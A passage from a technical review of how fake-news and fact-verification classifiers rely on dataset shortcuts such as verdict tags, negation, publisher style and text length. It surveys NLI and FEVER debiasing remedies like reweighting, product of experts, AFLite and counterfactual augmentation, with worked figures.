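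| Estonian | Tallinn's tap water contains dangerous lead; boil it before drinking. | The water company and the health board confirm that lead is within the limits and the water is drinkable. |

The true statements respond to the claims made in the false ones. The Spanish answer ends "no existe tal prohibición" ("no such ban exists"), which makes little sense unless someone has already claimed that there is a ban. In the six pairs, five of the true statements contain a negation and none of the false ones do. A program that labeled statements with a negation true and the rest false would get 11 of the 12 right without using any facts about their topics.

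A model could therefore do well on this dataset by separating corrections from claims. It might then accept "The mayor of Eastbrook never sold the water supply" even if she had sold it, and flag a plain report that she had opened a library. This is an inference from a few printed examples, which the team may have picked for their clarity. Counting the negations in each class of the full corpus would be a simple check.

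Classifiers may also rely on signs of AI writing, since a language model wrote most of the true class. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites 2023 research in which fake-news detectors were biased against AI-written text and flagged even real news that a language model had paraphrased. A classifier trained on *PolyTruth* might learn the opposite bias and accept AI-written disinformation as true.

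The paper doesn't compare scores with and without the tags, so the effect of removing them on the 87.1% is unknown. It also doesn't report how many statements had tags or what replaced them.

### House style

In the ISOT corpus, the marker "(Reuters)" works much like a verdict tag, since it appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Verma deleted the agency's name throughout and removed duplicate articles, but the F1 of a logistic regression fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814.

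Verma then deleted the single words with the largest weights:

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 100 | 0.960 |
| 500 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

The most predictive words included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of Reuters reports, and "video", "featured", "image" and "getty", which come from picture captions and credits on websites. These words are part of source style, the wording and formatting that identify an article's publisher but are unrelated to its truth. Deleting them has little effect because a 400-word article contains many other signs of its origin. Source style is also easy to learn, since 543 training articles were enough for an F1 of 0.933.

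Every real article in ISOT comes from Reuters and every fake one comes from somewhere else, a problem that deleting words cannot fix. A model that classified articles by source would get false Reuters stories and true stories from the other outlets wrong, but ISOT contains neither. Verma argues that without such articles, researchers cannot use the dataset to tell whether a model recognises publishers or judges truth.

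### New topics

A topic-disjoint test uses articles on topics that the model did not see in training. Verma made one from ISOT's subject labels. The training set combined Reuters stories about US politics with fake articles from three sections, and the test set combined Reuters world news with fake articles from three other sections. The best linear model's F1 fell from 0.990 to 0.807.

Much of this fall comes from the change in class proportions. Fake articles make up 46.1% of the usual test set but only 11.9% of this one, or about 1,310 of 11,024. The model still caught 95% of them, but it also flagged about 5.5% of the roughly 9,700 real articles. These 530 or so false alarms made up 30% of all the articles it flagged.

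To correct for the proportions, Verma repeatedly drew random samples of about 1,530 real articles, which brought the share of fakes back to 46.1%. At the same error rate, each sample produces only about 84 false alarms, and F1 rises to 0.943. The remaining loss of 4.8 points is a fairer estimate of the new topics' effect. Verma also reports a loss of 5.2 points in average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks fake articles above real ones. But average precision also tends to fall when fakes become rarer, so it doesn't separate the effect of the topics from that of the proportions as cleanly as he suggests.

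The correction helps explain the drop, but someone using the classifier would still have to deal with all 530 false alarms. The test was also lenient. Reuters supplied the real articles for both training and testing, so the model could still recognise Reuters' style on an unfamiliar topic.

A more powerful model, DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT), did worse. It scored 0.999 on the usual test and 0.259 on the new topics, where it caught nearly all the fake articles but also flagged about 77% of the real ones. Correcting for class proportions raised its F1 to only 0.689. The validation set, which researchers use to choose between versions of a model, covered the same topics as the training set, so DistilBERT's score of 0.9995 on it did not show the problem. Repeating the experiment with different random starting points gave similar results.

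DistilBERT may have learned features so specific to Reuters' political reporting that they didn't apply to Reuters' world news. It still ranked most fake articles above most real ones, and the best possible cutoff would have raised its F1 to 0.80. But finding that cutoff requires labelled articles on the new topics, which a user may not have. The experiment also covers only one small model with standard settings, so it doesn't prove that every larger model would fail in this way.

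Testing on later articles instead of new topics barely lowered scores. The linear model scored 0.991 after the same correction, presumably because the publishers' styles changed little over the roughly two years that the corpus mainly covers. A split by date can therefore make this kind of classifier look robust when it isn't.

### New datasets

A cross-dataset test is more demanding because it also uses examples that were collected differently. Verma trained three models on the cleaned ISOT corpus and tested them on 1,267 PolitiFact statements from LIAR, counting the three lowest grades as fake. Their ROC-AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, where guessing would give 0.50. All three models were less accurate than always answering "real", which would be right 56.4% of the time.

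The models hadn't learned a general way to detect falsehoods. But this test alone can't show that source style caused their failure, because the texts also differ in length. LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles about 415. LIAR is also hard for content-only classifiers, even those trained on it.

A comparison between datasets of full articles avoids the difference in length. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, a paper from a student workshop at the computational linguistics conference EACL, trained BERT on four datasets in turn. Three have labels for individual articles: ISOT, FakeNewsNet and a dataset from a competition on the website Kaggle. The fourth, NELA-GT-2019, covers 261 news sources and uses publisher labels. The macro-F1 scores were:

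| Trained on | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on FakeNewsNet | Tested on ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

The model trained on ISOT was almost perfect on ISOT itself but the worst of the four on the other datasets. On FakeNewsNet, about three quarters of the articles are real and its accuracy was 28.5%, so it must have labeled most of the real ones fake. On Kaggle, its accuracy of 54.8% and macro-F1 of 0.354 are exactly what a program would get by giving every article the same label. A model that had learned "Reuters is real and everything else is fake" would behave like this. Kishi and colleagues also conclude that it had mainly learned to tell sources apart.

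Some of these differences have other causes. FakeNewsNet is mostly about entertainment and the other datasets are mostly about politics, so topic probably accounts for part of the drop. The Kaggle model did better on ISOT than on its own test set, so the Kaggle test set may be unusually hard or have unreliable labels, which makes comparisons with it risky.

Training on many publishers seems to help. Adding NELA-GT-2019 to the ISOT training data raised macro-F1 from 0.354 to 0.704 on Kaggle and from 0.224 to 0.589 on FakeNewsNet. However, NELA-GT-2019 alone reached 0.671 and 0.600, so ISOT added very little. The 0.961 on ISOT is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the wider NELA collection includes Reuters. If the 2019 edition does too, the model could have learned Reuters' style there. On articles from the following year's edition, the NELA model's score fell from 0.787 to 0.613.

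### Events, sources and length

Rumour datasets have a similar problem with events. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, examined three collections of tweets, Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME. To build the first two, researchers took events from fact-checking sites, searched Twitter for keywords, and gave every tweet about an event the same label. The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 tweets about it are labelled "true", and 78 contain the words "paul walker".

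With a random split, some tweets about an event go into training and others into the test, so a model can learn to label tweets that mention "paul walker" as true. Keeping all tweets about an event on the same side of the split prevents this. When Wu and Hooi did so on Twitter16, the best accuracy among eight existing models fell from 90.2% to 44.3%. Guessing would give about 25%, since the dataset has four classes of similar size (true, false and unverified rumours, and tweets that are not rumours).

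Twitter15 and Twitter16 also combine tweets from several earlier collections to balance the classes. Some of those collections supplied only one class, and their tweets differ in how widely and quickly they spread. Wu and Hooi trained a random forest on only the number of comments and reposts each tweet received and the length of time over which it received them. Without using any text, it reached 55.6% on Twitter16 with unseen events, beating all eight models. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, it reached only 26.9%.

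Even the length of a text can indicate its class. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) reports that fake articles in the Urdu dataset Ax-to-Grind average 117 words and real ones 35. Haroon attributes this difference to the brevity of genuine breaking news. Another possible reason is that some of the fake items came from fact-checking portals, where the text may include an explanation, while the real ones came from news sites. Deleting a few verdict words would barely reduce the 82-word difference.

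### New publishers

If source style is the main cue, accuracy should drop when the test articles come from unfamiliar publishers. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, tested this on the 2018 edition of NELA. RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, was 96.9% accurate with a random split and 80.4% on average when no website appeared in both training and testing. The second figure had a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, so it depended heavily on which websites were in the test set.

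Verhoeven and colleagues built misinfo-general, their benchmark of 4.2 million articles, to measure such effects separately. They masked the publishers' references to themselves and removed duplicates, then trained a classifier for each kind of change. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification:

| New in the test articles | MCC on familiar material | MCC on new material |
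|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Event (the covid-19 pandemic) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topic | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publisher | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Other "questionable" sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The pandemic didn't reduce the model's performance, even though it brought in many new words, perhaps because publishers wrote about it in their usual way. Performance dropped most when the training data had no right-leaning publishers, so part of what the model had learned as a sign of unreliability was probably political.

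The loss on new publishers was moderate only because the training data contained so many publishers. When Verhoeven and colleagues kept just the most prolific publisher in each rating category, the average drop in MCC grew from 0.1 to 0.5, even though hundreds of thousands of articles remained. Datasets such as ISOT and the Indonesian headlines resemble this restricted version because, in each, a single outlet supplies all the true examples.

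A model trained to name the publisher of each article reached an MCC of only 0.18, so memorising individual publishers can't fully explain the classifier's results. But a model that fails at this task could still use style to tell a tabloid from a news agency, which is much easier than picking out one publisher among hundreds.

### Style as a weak signal

Some researchers argue that a classifier is right to use style. Unreliable outlets often write more emotionally, and a careful reader would take that into account. Verhoeven and colleagues hold that models should use style without overfitting to the habits of particular publishers. This is reasonable if stylistic cues still work on new publishers and are related to whether an article is true.

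There is some evidence that what classifiers learn carries over to unfamiliar sources. An MCC of 0.37 on unfamiliar publishers and 80% accuracy on unfamiliar websites are both well above guessing. *Fake News Theories* (2026) finds that features such as coherence, complexity and negativity made a moderate contribution in three datasets. However, that comparison measures how much a classifier used each feature within each dataset, so it doesn't show that a rule learned on one dataset works on another. Where information about the publisher was available, it was the strongest feature, with 97.2% of the total importance in one dataset and 45.8% in another.

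Wu and Hooi offer more direct support. They added a summary of each publisher's other posts to a simple text classifier, which raised the best accuracy on unseen events to about 62% on Twitter15 and 65% on Twitter16. The method also helped when they trained on one dataset and tested on the other. But both datasets combine the same kinds of sources, and the test separated events but not publishers. On PHEME, where mixed sources can't help, the method beat the best existing model by only 2.9 points. Much of the larger gains on Twitter15 and Twitter16 may therefore come from the classifier recognising where the tweets were collected.

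A different weakness of the evidence from NELA and misinfo-general is that its labels are publisher ratings. A model can match them by recognising unreliable outlets, even if it can't tell which of their articles are false. Verhoeven and colleagues checked by hand 157 articles sampled across publisher types and judged only 30 to be probably or almost certainly not credible.

Testing the signal against truth requires articles that someone has checked individually. Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018), in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, trained a classifier on articles from eight sources, labelled by reputation, and tested it on two collections of individually checked articles. In the first, 145 articles on many subjects that Snopes had investigated, the labels "hoax" and "propaganda" often coincided with false stories. In the second, 1,380 articles about the 2016 US election, the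 classifier labelled mostly true and mostly false articles almost alike, most often as "hoax". The second collection had only 64 mostly false articles, but the contrast suggests that much of the apparent style signal reflected topic.

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* summarises 2018 research by Potthast and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Classifiers using writing style distinguished hyperpartisan articles from mainstream ones with an F1 of 0.78, but fake articles from real ones with an F1 of only 0.46.

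Style therefore seems to be a usable clue to the kind of outlet that published an article, and it could help a fact-checker decide which unfamiliar websites to look at first. The near-chance results on LIAR suggest that style is a poor clue to whether a particular claim is true. It may also fail on outlets that imitate respectable journalism, which is how Verhoeven and colleagues explain the drop to 0.23 on "questionable" sources.

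## What has research on other text classifiers found about shortcuts and their remedies?

Text classifiers in many other fields also rely on accidental cues. Researchers have studied this most closely in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The remedies they developed usually recover part of the accuracy that a model loses when the cue is missing, but most lower scores on ordinary test data by a few points. Deleting a verdict tag should work better than any of these remedies.

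### Hypotheses that reveal their own label

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis. The correct label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis certain, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if the hypothesis might be true. An evidence-based classifier has nearly the same task, with the retrieved evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

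The best-known dataset, SNLI, has about 550,000 pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photo and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Their instructions included an example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

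Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, although the label should be impossible to tell without the caption. Always giving the most common label would have been right 34.3% of the time. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the classifier was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

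The workers' habits explain this. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. For entailment they replaced specific words with general ones, and for neutral hypotheses they added a purpose. The example in the instructions does both, so it may have suggested these strategies. Neutral hypotheses also tended to be long and entailed ones short. Haroon compares this cue to the length differences in fake news datasets.

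Full models, which read both sentences, seem to use the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some easy examples may be easy for good reasons, since a dog is an animal. The 72.7% score is far above chance, so the model had also learned something about the premises.

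Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label. The margin was largest on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%), where people had written the hypotheses for the dataset. But the model also scored 86.6% on a dataset that software had generated from older annotations, where the best published result for models given both sentences was 80.6%, so human writing habits are not the only source of such cues.

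### Overlapping words

A cue can also lie in the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although every content word matches. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 examples in the MultiNLI training data where the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis and entails it, but only 261 where it contains all the words and does not entail it. In 133 of those 261, only the premise has a negation, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut based on negation.

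McCoy and colleagues tested whether models had learned to infer entailment from shared words. They used templates to generate HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs for which this rule gives the right answer half the time. Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right on the pairs where the rule works. On the other half, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

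The 261 exceptions in MultiNLI correspond to untagged false statements in a dataset with verdict tags, and there were evidently too few of them to keep the models from learning the shortcut. The models did better when McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training data, so the failures were at least partly due to the data.

### The word "not" in arguments

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then picks the assumption that connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

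The best of 20 BERT runs was 77% accurate, close to the 80% average of untrained people. Given only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, BERT still reached 71%. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of the arguments. In those cases, choosing the assumption that contained it was right 61% of the time.

The 71% shows that cues were available, but a model that read the whole argument might have ignored them. To test this, Niven and Kao added a second copy of every test argument with the claim negated, which makes the other assumption correct. A model that relies on "not" then gets one copy right and the other wrong. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its average was 50%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That seems fair for these models, but the training set had only 1,210 arguments,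 so the result is weak evidence about what BERT could have learned from more data.

### FEVER and its negations

FEVER is a large fact-verification dataset. Crowd workers wrote claims based on Wikipedia and altered many to make them false. A model receives a claim with evidence from Wikipedia and labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, gave BERT only the claims, and it labeled 61.7% of them correctly. Always giving the same label would have scored 33.3%, and a leading system that also read the evidence scored only about 8 points higher than BERT.

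BERT's original training text included Wikipedia, so some of its correct answers might have come from facts it learned there. Schuster and colleagues tested this by training another network on the claims twice, once with word representations learned from a huge collection of text and once with random ones. The network scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones. Background knowledge therefore explains little of that network's success, most of which probably comes from the wording of the claims.

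They then ranked two-word phrases by a measure called local mutual information:

LMI(phrase, label) = p(phrase, label) × log( p(label | phrase) / p(label) )

The first factor favours common phrases, and the second favours phrases that predict the label. Most of the top ten phrases for "refuted" were negations, and they were just as predictive in the development set, which researchers use for evaluation because FEVER's test labels are hidden:

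| Phrase | Refuted, training set | Refuted, development set |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| unable to | 88% | 95% |

Adding a negation is an easy way to make a true sentence false, but many negated sentences are true. Schuster and colleagues mention the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was correct until July 2019. In the sample pairs from *PolyTruth*, negation was more common in the true statements because they were corrections. A model that had learned from FEVER to treat negation as a sign of falsehood would probably get most of those pairs wrong.

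To remove the cue from the evaluation, Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set. For each original pair, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that contradict the original facts but have the same relation to each other. Crossing the old and new sentences gives two more pairs with the opposite label:

| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor and director |
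|---|---|---|
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor** | Supported (original pair) | Refuted |
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor** | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim now appears once with each label, so a model that ignores the evidence gets half of the four pairs right. The full set has 956 pairs from 239 originals. BERT was 86.2% accurate on the supported and refuted claims of the development set, but only 58.3% accurate on the generated pairs. The leading evidence-reading system fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

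The label "generated" suggests that these scores leave out the original pairs. If so, the scores are better than they look, because a model that judged by the claim alone and got an original pair right would get only one of the other three right. A score near 58% would then mean that the models did use the evidence, though much less reliably than their ordinary scores implied.

### Reweighting

Schuster and colleagues' remedy was to make some training examples count more than others. Each example i gets a weight of 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ cannot be negative. A program chooses the α values that minimise

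Σⱼ maxₖ b(j, k) + λ‖α‖

Here b(j, k) is the weighted share of claims containing phrase j that have label k. The first term shrinks as each phrase becomes more evenly spread over the labels, and the second discourages extreme weights. For example, a supported claim containing "did not" gets a high weight.

The program reduced the weighted share of "did not" claims labelled "refuted" from 83% to 35%, as intended. But BERT's accuracy on the generated pairs rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%, while its score on the development set fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. An older network gained 3.4 points on the generated pairs and lost 4.8 on the development set. Balancing individual phrases evidently leaves other cues in place, such as combinations of words.

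Another version of reweighting starts with a model that sees only the shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used it as a baseline. The weight of an example is one minus the probability that the shortcut-only model gives to the correct label. In the earlier worked example with 60% tag coverage, a model that sees only whether a tag is present would produce these weights:

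| Statements | Number | Probability of the correct label | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, tagged | 3,000 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| False, untagged | 2,000 | 29% | 0.71 | 1,429 |
| True, untagged | 5,000 | 71% | 0.29 | 1,429 |

The two untagged groups now have equal weight, so a missing tag is no longer evidence that a claim is true, and the best rule is to judge claims by their content. Accuracy on the benchmark falls from 80% to 70%, but accuracy on new claims without tags rises from 50% to 70%.

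Clark and colleagues point out that reweighting needs at least a few examples that the shortcut doesn't explain. If every false statement had a tag, all the weights would be zero and the model would have nothing to learn from.

### Product of experts

A product of experts also starts with a shortcut-only model, but combines its predictions with those of the main model during training. For each label, the combined probability p̂ is proportional to the product of the main model's probability p and the shortcut-only model's probability b:

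p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Softmax rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Training adjusts only the main model, to make p̂ fit the labels. Afterwards, researchers discard the shortcut-only model and use p alone.

Take an untagged statement that looks false in the worked example. The tag-only model gives it a 2/7 probability of being false. Suppose the main model, going by the wording, gives it 0.7:

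- False: 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.200
- True: 0.3 × 5/7 = 0.214
- Combined probability of false: 0.200 / (0.200 + 0.214) = 48.3%

This matches the training data, where 1,400 of the 2,900 such statements are false, so training does not push the main model away from 0.7. An ordinary model would answer "true" for these statements. In a product of experts, the tag-only model accounts for the missing tag during training, and when the tag-only model is removed, the main model answers "false".

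Clark and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to a verdict tag. They put a "0", "1" or "2" in front of every MultiNLI hypothesis, and in the training data this token matched the label 80% of the time. They tested the models on data with the same pattern and on data with random tokens:

| Training method | Accuracy, token matches 80% of the time | Accuracy, token random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5% | 69.4% |
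| Reweighting | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| Product of experts | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary, with random tokens in training too | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The token cost the ordinary model 9.5 points on data where it was useless, and the product of experts recovered 6.9 of them.

The product of experts assumes that, within each class, the shortcut is unrelated to the rest of the text. When Clark and colleagues added a second token that revealed whether the first was reliable, the method reached only 71.9%, because the main model had learned to cancel out the shortcut-only model where the shortcut was unreliable. A variant that learns how much weight to give the shortcut-only model on each example reached 75.8%. Tagged data could easily violate the independence assumption, for instance if one fact-checker tags every false claim and another, writing in a different language, tags none.

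On FEVER, the shortcut-only model can be one that reads only the claim. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports that this approach gained 9.8 points on the symmetric test, about three times the gain from Schuster and colleagues' reweighting. Accuracy on the development set fell by about 1.5 points. But simple reweighting sometimes does better than a product of experts. On HANS, it raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 69.2%, while Clark and colleagues' product of experts raised it to 67.9%.

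*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) presents a method that doesn't require naming the shortcut. It replaces the shortcut-only model with a very small network, assuming that a weak learner will pick up mostly easy cues. This raised accuracy on the symmetric test from 55.1% to 60.0% but lowered it on the development set from 85.6% to 82.0%. The larger loss makes sense because a weak learner also picks up simple patterns that are legitimate.

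### Filtering out easy examples

Adversarial filtering removes the examples that a simple model finds too easy. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed an algorithm called AFLite, which works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, and use it to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and test it on the other.
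3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these tests in which the classifier got it right.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, and repeat until the rest are hard enough or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

AFLite removes easy examples from a dataset without anyone having to identify the shortcut. A strict version cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and that of a hypothesis-only version fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. Because the test examples were filtered too, the 30-point drop shows how much harder the benchmark became, not how much accuracy the model would lose on ordinary data. Training on 92,000 random examples lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and training on the filtered set would probably lower it more.

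A milder version kept 182,000 examples. RoBERTa trained on these did better on the three kinds of HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, and on one kind it scored 46.3% instead of 28.2%.

The filter can't distinguish a shortcut from an example that is easy for good reasons. Human accuracy on the strict version also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Filtering can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues warn that if researchers remove all contradictions containing "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two classes. They suggest balancing cues across the labels instead.

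### Counterfactual pairs

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid people to edit texts just enough to change the label. One task was to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa. If a horror film gets a bad review and the edited version praises the same film, "horror" appears once with each label, so the word no longer helps predict the label.

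A linear classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews was 80% accurate on other original reviews and 51% accurate on edited ones. Training on both versions raised these figures to 83.7% and 87.3%. For BERT, the fairest comparison is between two models trained on the same number of reviews, one on originals only and the other on both versions. The model trained on both was more accurate on edited reviews (95.1% versus 86.1%) but less accurate on original ones (88.5% versus 90.2%).

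Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the editors' style, since BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. But the mixture also improved results on Yelp reviews (from 85.3% to 89.4%) and tweets (from 79.3% to 82.9%), none of which the editors had edited.

Each review took about five minutes to edit, and the study cost $10,778. Editors don't need to know what the shortcut is, but they must know what makes a label correct. If they change only some of the relevant words, the relevant words they leave unchanged appear under both labels, and the model learns to ignore them. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) describes such partial editing as common, because editors tend to rely on a few simple patterns.

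The remedies compare as follows, with gains and losses in percentage points of accuracy:

| Remedy | What researchers must know beforehand | Gain where the shortcut fails | Loss on ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting phrases (BERT, FEVER) | That the cues are in the claims | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Product of experts, claim-only model (BERT, FEVER) | That the cues are in the claims | 9.8 | 1.5 |
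| Product of experts, weak model (BERT, FEVER) | Nothing specific | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| AFLite, milder version (RoBERTa, SNLI) | Nothing specific | 5.7 to 18.1 on HANS | No direct figure |
| Counterfactual pairs (BERT, film reviews) | What makes a label correct | 9.0 | 1.7 |

### Larger models and newer remedies

These experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and their models were tiny by current standards. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on MultiNLI and on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. They deleted all the nouns, which often makes a pair impossible for a person to judge, and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

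R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

The seven models that answer directly kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference; OLMo 3 kept 68% on MultiNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion. The one model that reasons before answering, Grok 4.7, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, although this result is based on only 400 examples per dataset.

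The models might have memorised MultiNLI, which is old and widely copied. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore collected 368 new pairs based on text written after 1 September 2026. All eight models, including Grok, kept more of their advantage on pairs in MultiNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on pairs written without its usual cues (37% to 57%). When the researchers instead left only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", all seven models they tested kept more of their advantage on the pairs without those cues.

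So larger models still use these cues when little else is left. But they were 93% to 98% accurate on intact pairs without the cues, so they can also do the task without relying on them. Guessing "contradiction" from the word "not" may be sensible when half the sentence is missing.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular dataset, can still teach a modern model new shortcuts. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found this in three instruction-tuned language models and tried to undo it afterwards. They split fine-tuning's change to the weights into ranked components and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. On a dataset of toxic comments, this shrank the accuracy gap due to the shortcut up to fivefold and lowered overall accuracy by less than 2 points. The method requires no knowledge of the shortcut and no retraining, but they call the evidence preliminary. When the shortcut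 was the only thing to learn, deleting the components returned the model to its state before fine-tuning.

The older remedies are still in use, and *MiMu* (2025) uses reweighting and products of experts as baselines. They also still have limits. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) concludes that penalising reliance on shortcuts helps but doesn't adequately separate shortcuts from the features that matter. In tests reported in *UNMASK* (2026), a product of experts roughly halved BERT's reliance on shortcuts, but the results were very uneven.

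### What carries over to verdict tags

A verdict tag is easier to deal with than most of these shortcuts, because deleting "(False)" leaves a claim's meaning intact, whereas deleting "did not" from a FEVER claim reverses it. The last row of Clark and colleagues' experiment indicates what deletion would achieve, since a random token carries no more information than a missing one. The model in that row scored 78.9%, about 2.6 points more than the product of experts and 3.5 more than reweighting. Deletion also works when every claim is tagged, where neither of those remedies can work. It keeps the 3,000 tagged claims of the worked example available for training, while reweighting ignores them and AFLite would probably remove most of them.

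The remedies are more useful for cues that can't be deleted, such as a fact-checker's way of phrasing a rumour. Researchers could train a shortcut-only model on sentence length, punctuation and reporting phrases, then combine it with the main model in a product of experts. This requires training examples in which the cue points to the wrong label, such as true statements in a fact-checker's wording. The ISOT corpus has no such exceptions, so a shortcut-only model that recognised Reuters would be right every time and leave the main model nothing to learn.

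A high claim-only score is weaker evidence of a shortcut in disinformation detection than in natural language inference. In natural language inference, the label describes how two sentences relate, so a high score from one sentence is a clear warning. But a claim about the real world can be absurd on its face, and a content-only classifier is supposed to detect that. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) found that RoBERTa did better on MultiFC with the claim alone than with a second sentence added, and describes such biases as less of a problem in naturally occurring claims than in FEVER's artificial ones. Some of that claim-only accuracy may be legitimate, but the score alone doesn't show how much.

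Symmetric tests carry over to evidence-based classifiers because researchers can write evidence that reverses the answer, or find it, as they did for the VitaminC dataset. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), they built that dataset in response to changes in Wikipedia's text over time, pairing similar passages so that one supports a claim and the other contradicts it. A content-only classifier has no evidence to swap, so its test pairs would need edited claims, each with its own fact-check.

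## How can one test whether a given classifier relies on leaked verdicts?

The most direct test is to change a verdict cue and see whether the classifier's output changes. This only works for cues that someone has already found, so it makes sense to start with tests on the data, which take less work. Those tests can show that a cue predicts the label, but not that a particular classifier uses it.

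### Word counts

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word w and a label y occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, y) = log₂ [ p(w, y) / (p(w) × p(y)) ]

Here p(w) is the share of statements that contain the word, p(y) is the share with the label, and p(w, y) is the share with both. A word unrelated to the label scores 0. In the earlier worked example, each class has 5,000 statements and 3,000 of the false ones carry a tag, so "(False)" scores

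log₂ [ 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.5) ] = 1 bit

No word can score higher when the classes are balanced, because a word can at most raise the probability of a label from 50% to 100%.

PMI favours rare words, so a name that occurs only once, in a false statement, also scores 1 bit. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) uses PMI to choose misleading words to insert into a dataset, and corrects for this bias. Multiplying PMI by p(w, y), as in the local mutual information used on FEVER, also corrects for it. The tag then scores 0.3 and the name 0.0001.

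A ranking of words leaves out the more harmful half of the shortcut, which is that a missing tag suggests "true". The absence of a tag has a PMI of 0.51 bits with the true class, but it never appears in the ranking because it isn't a word.

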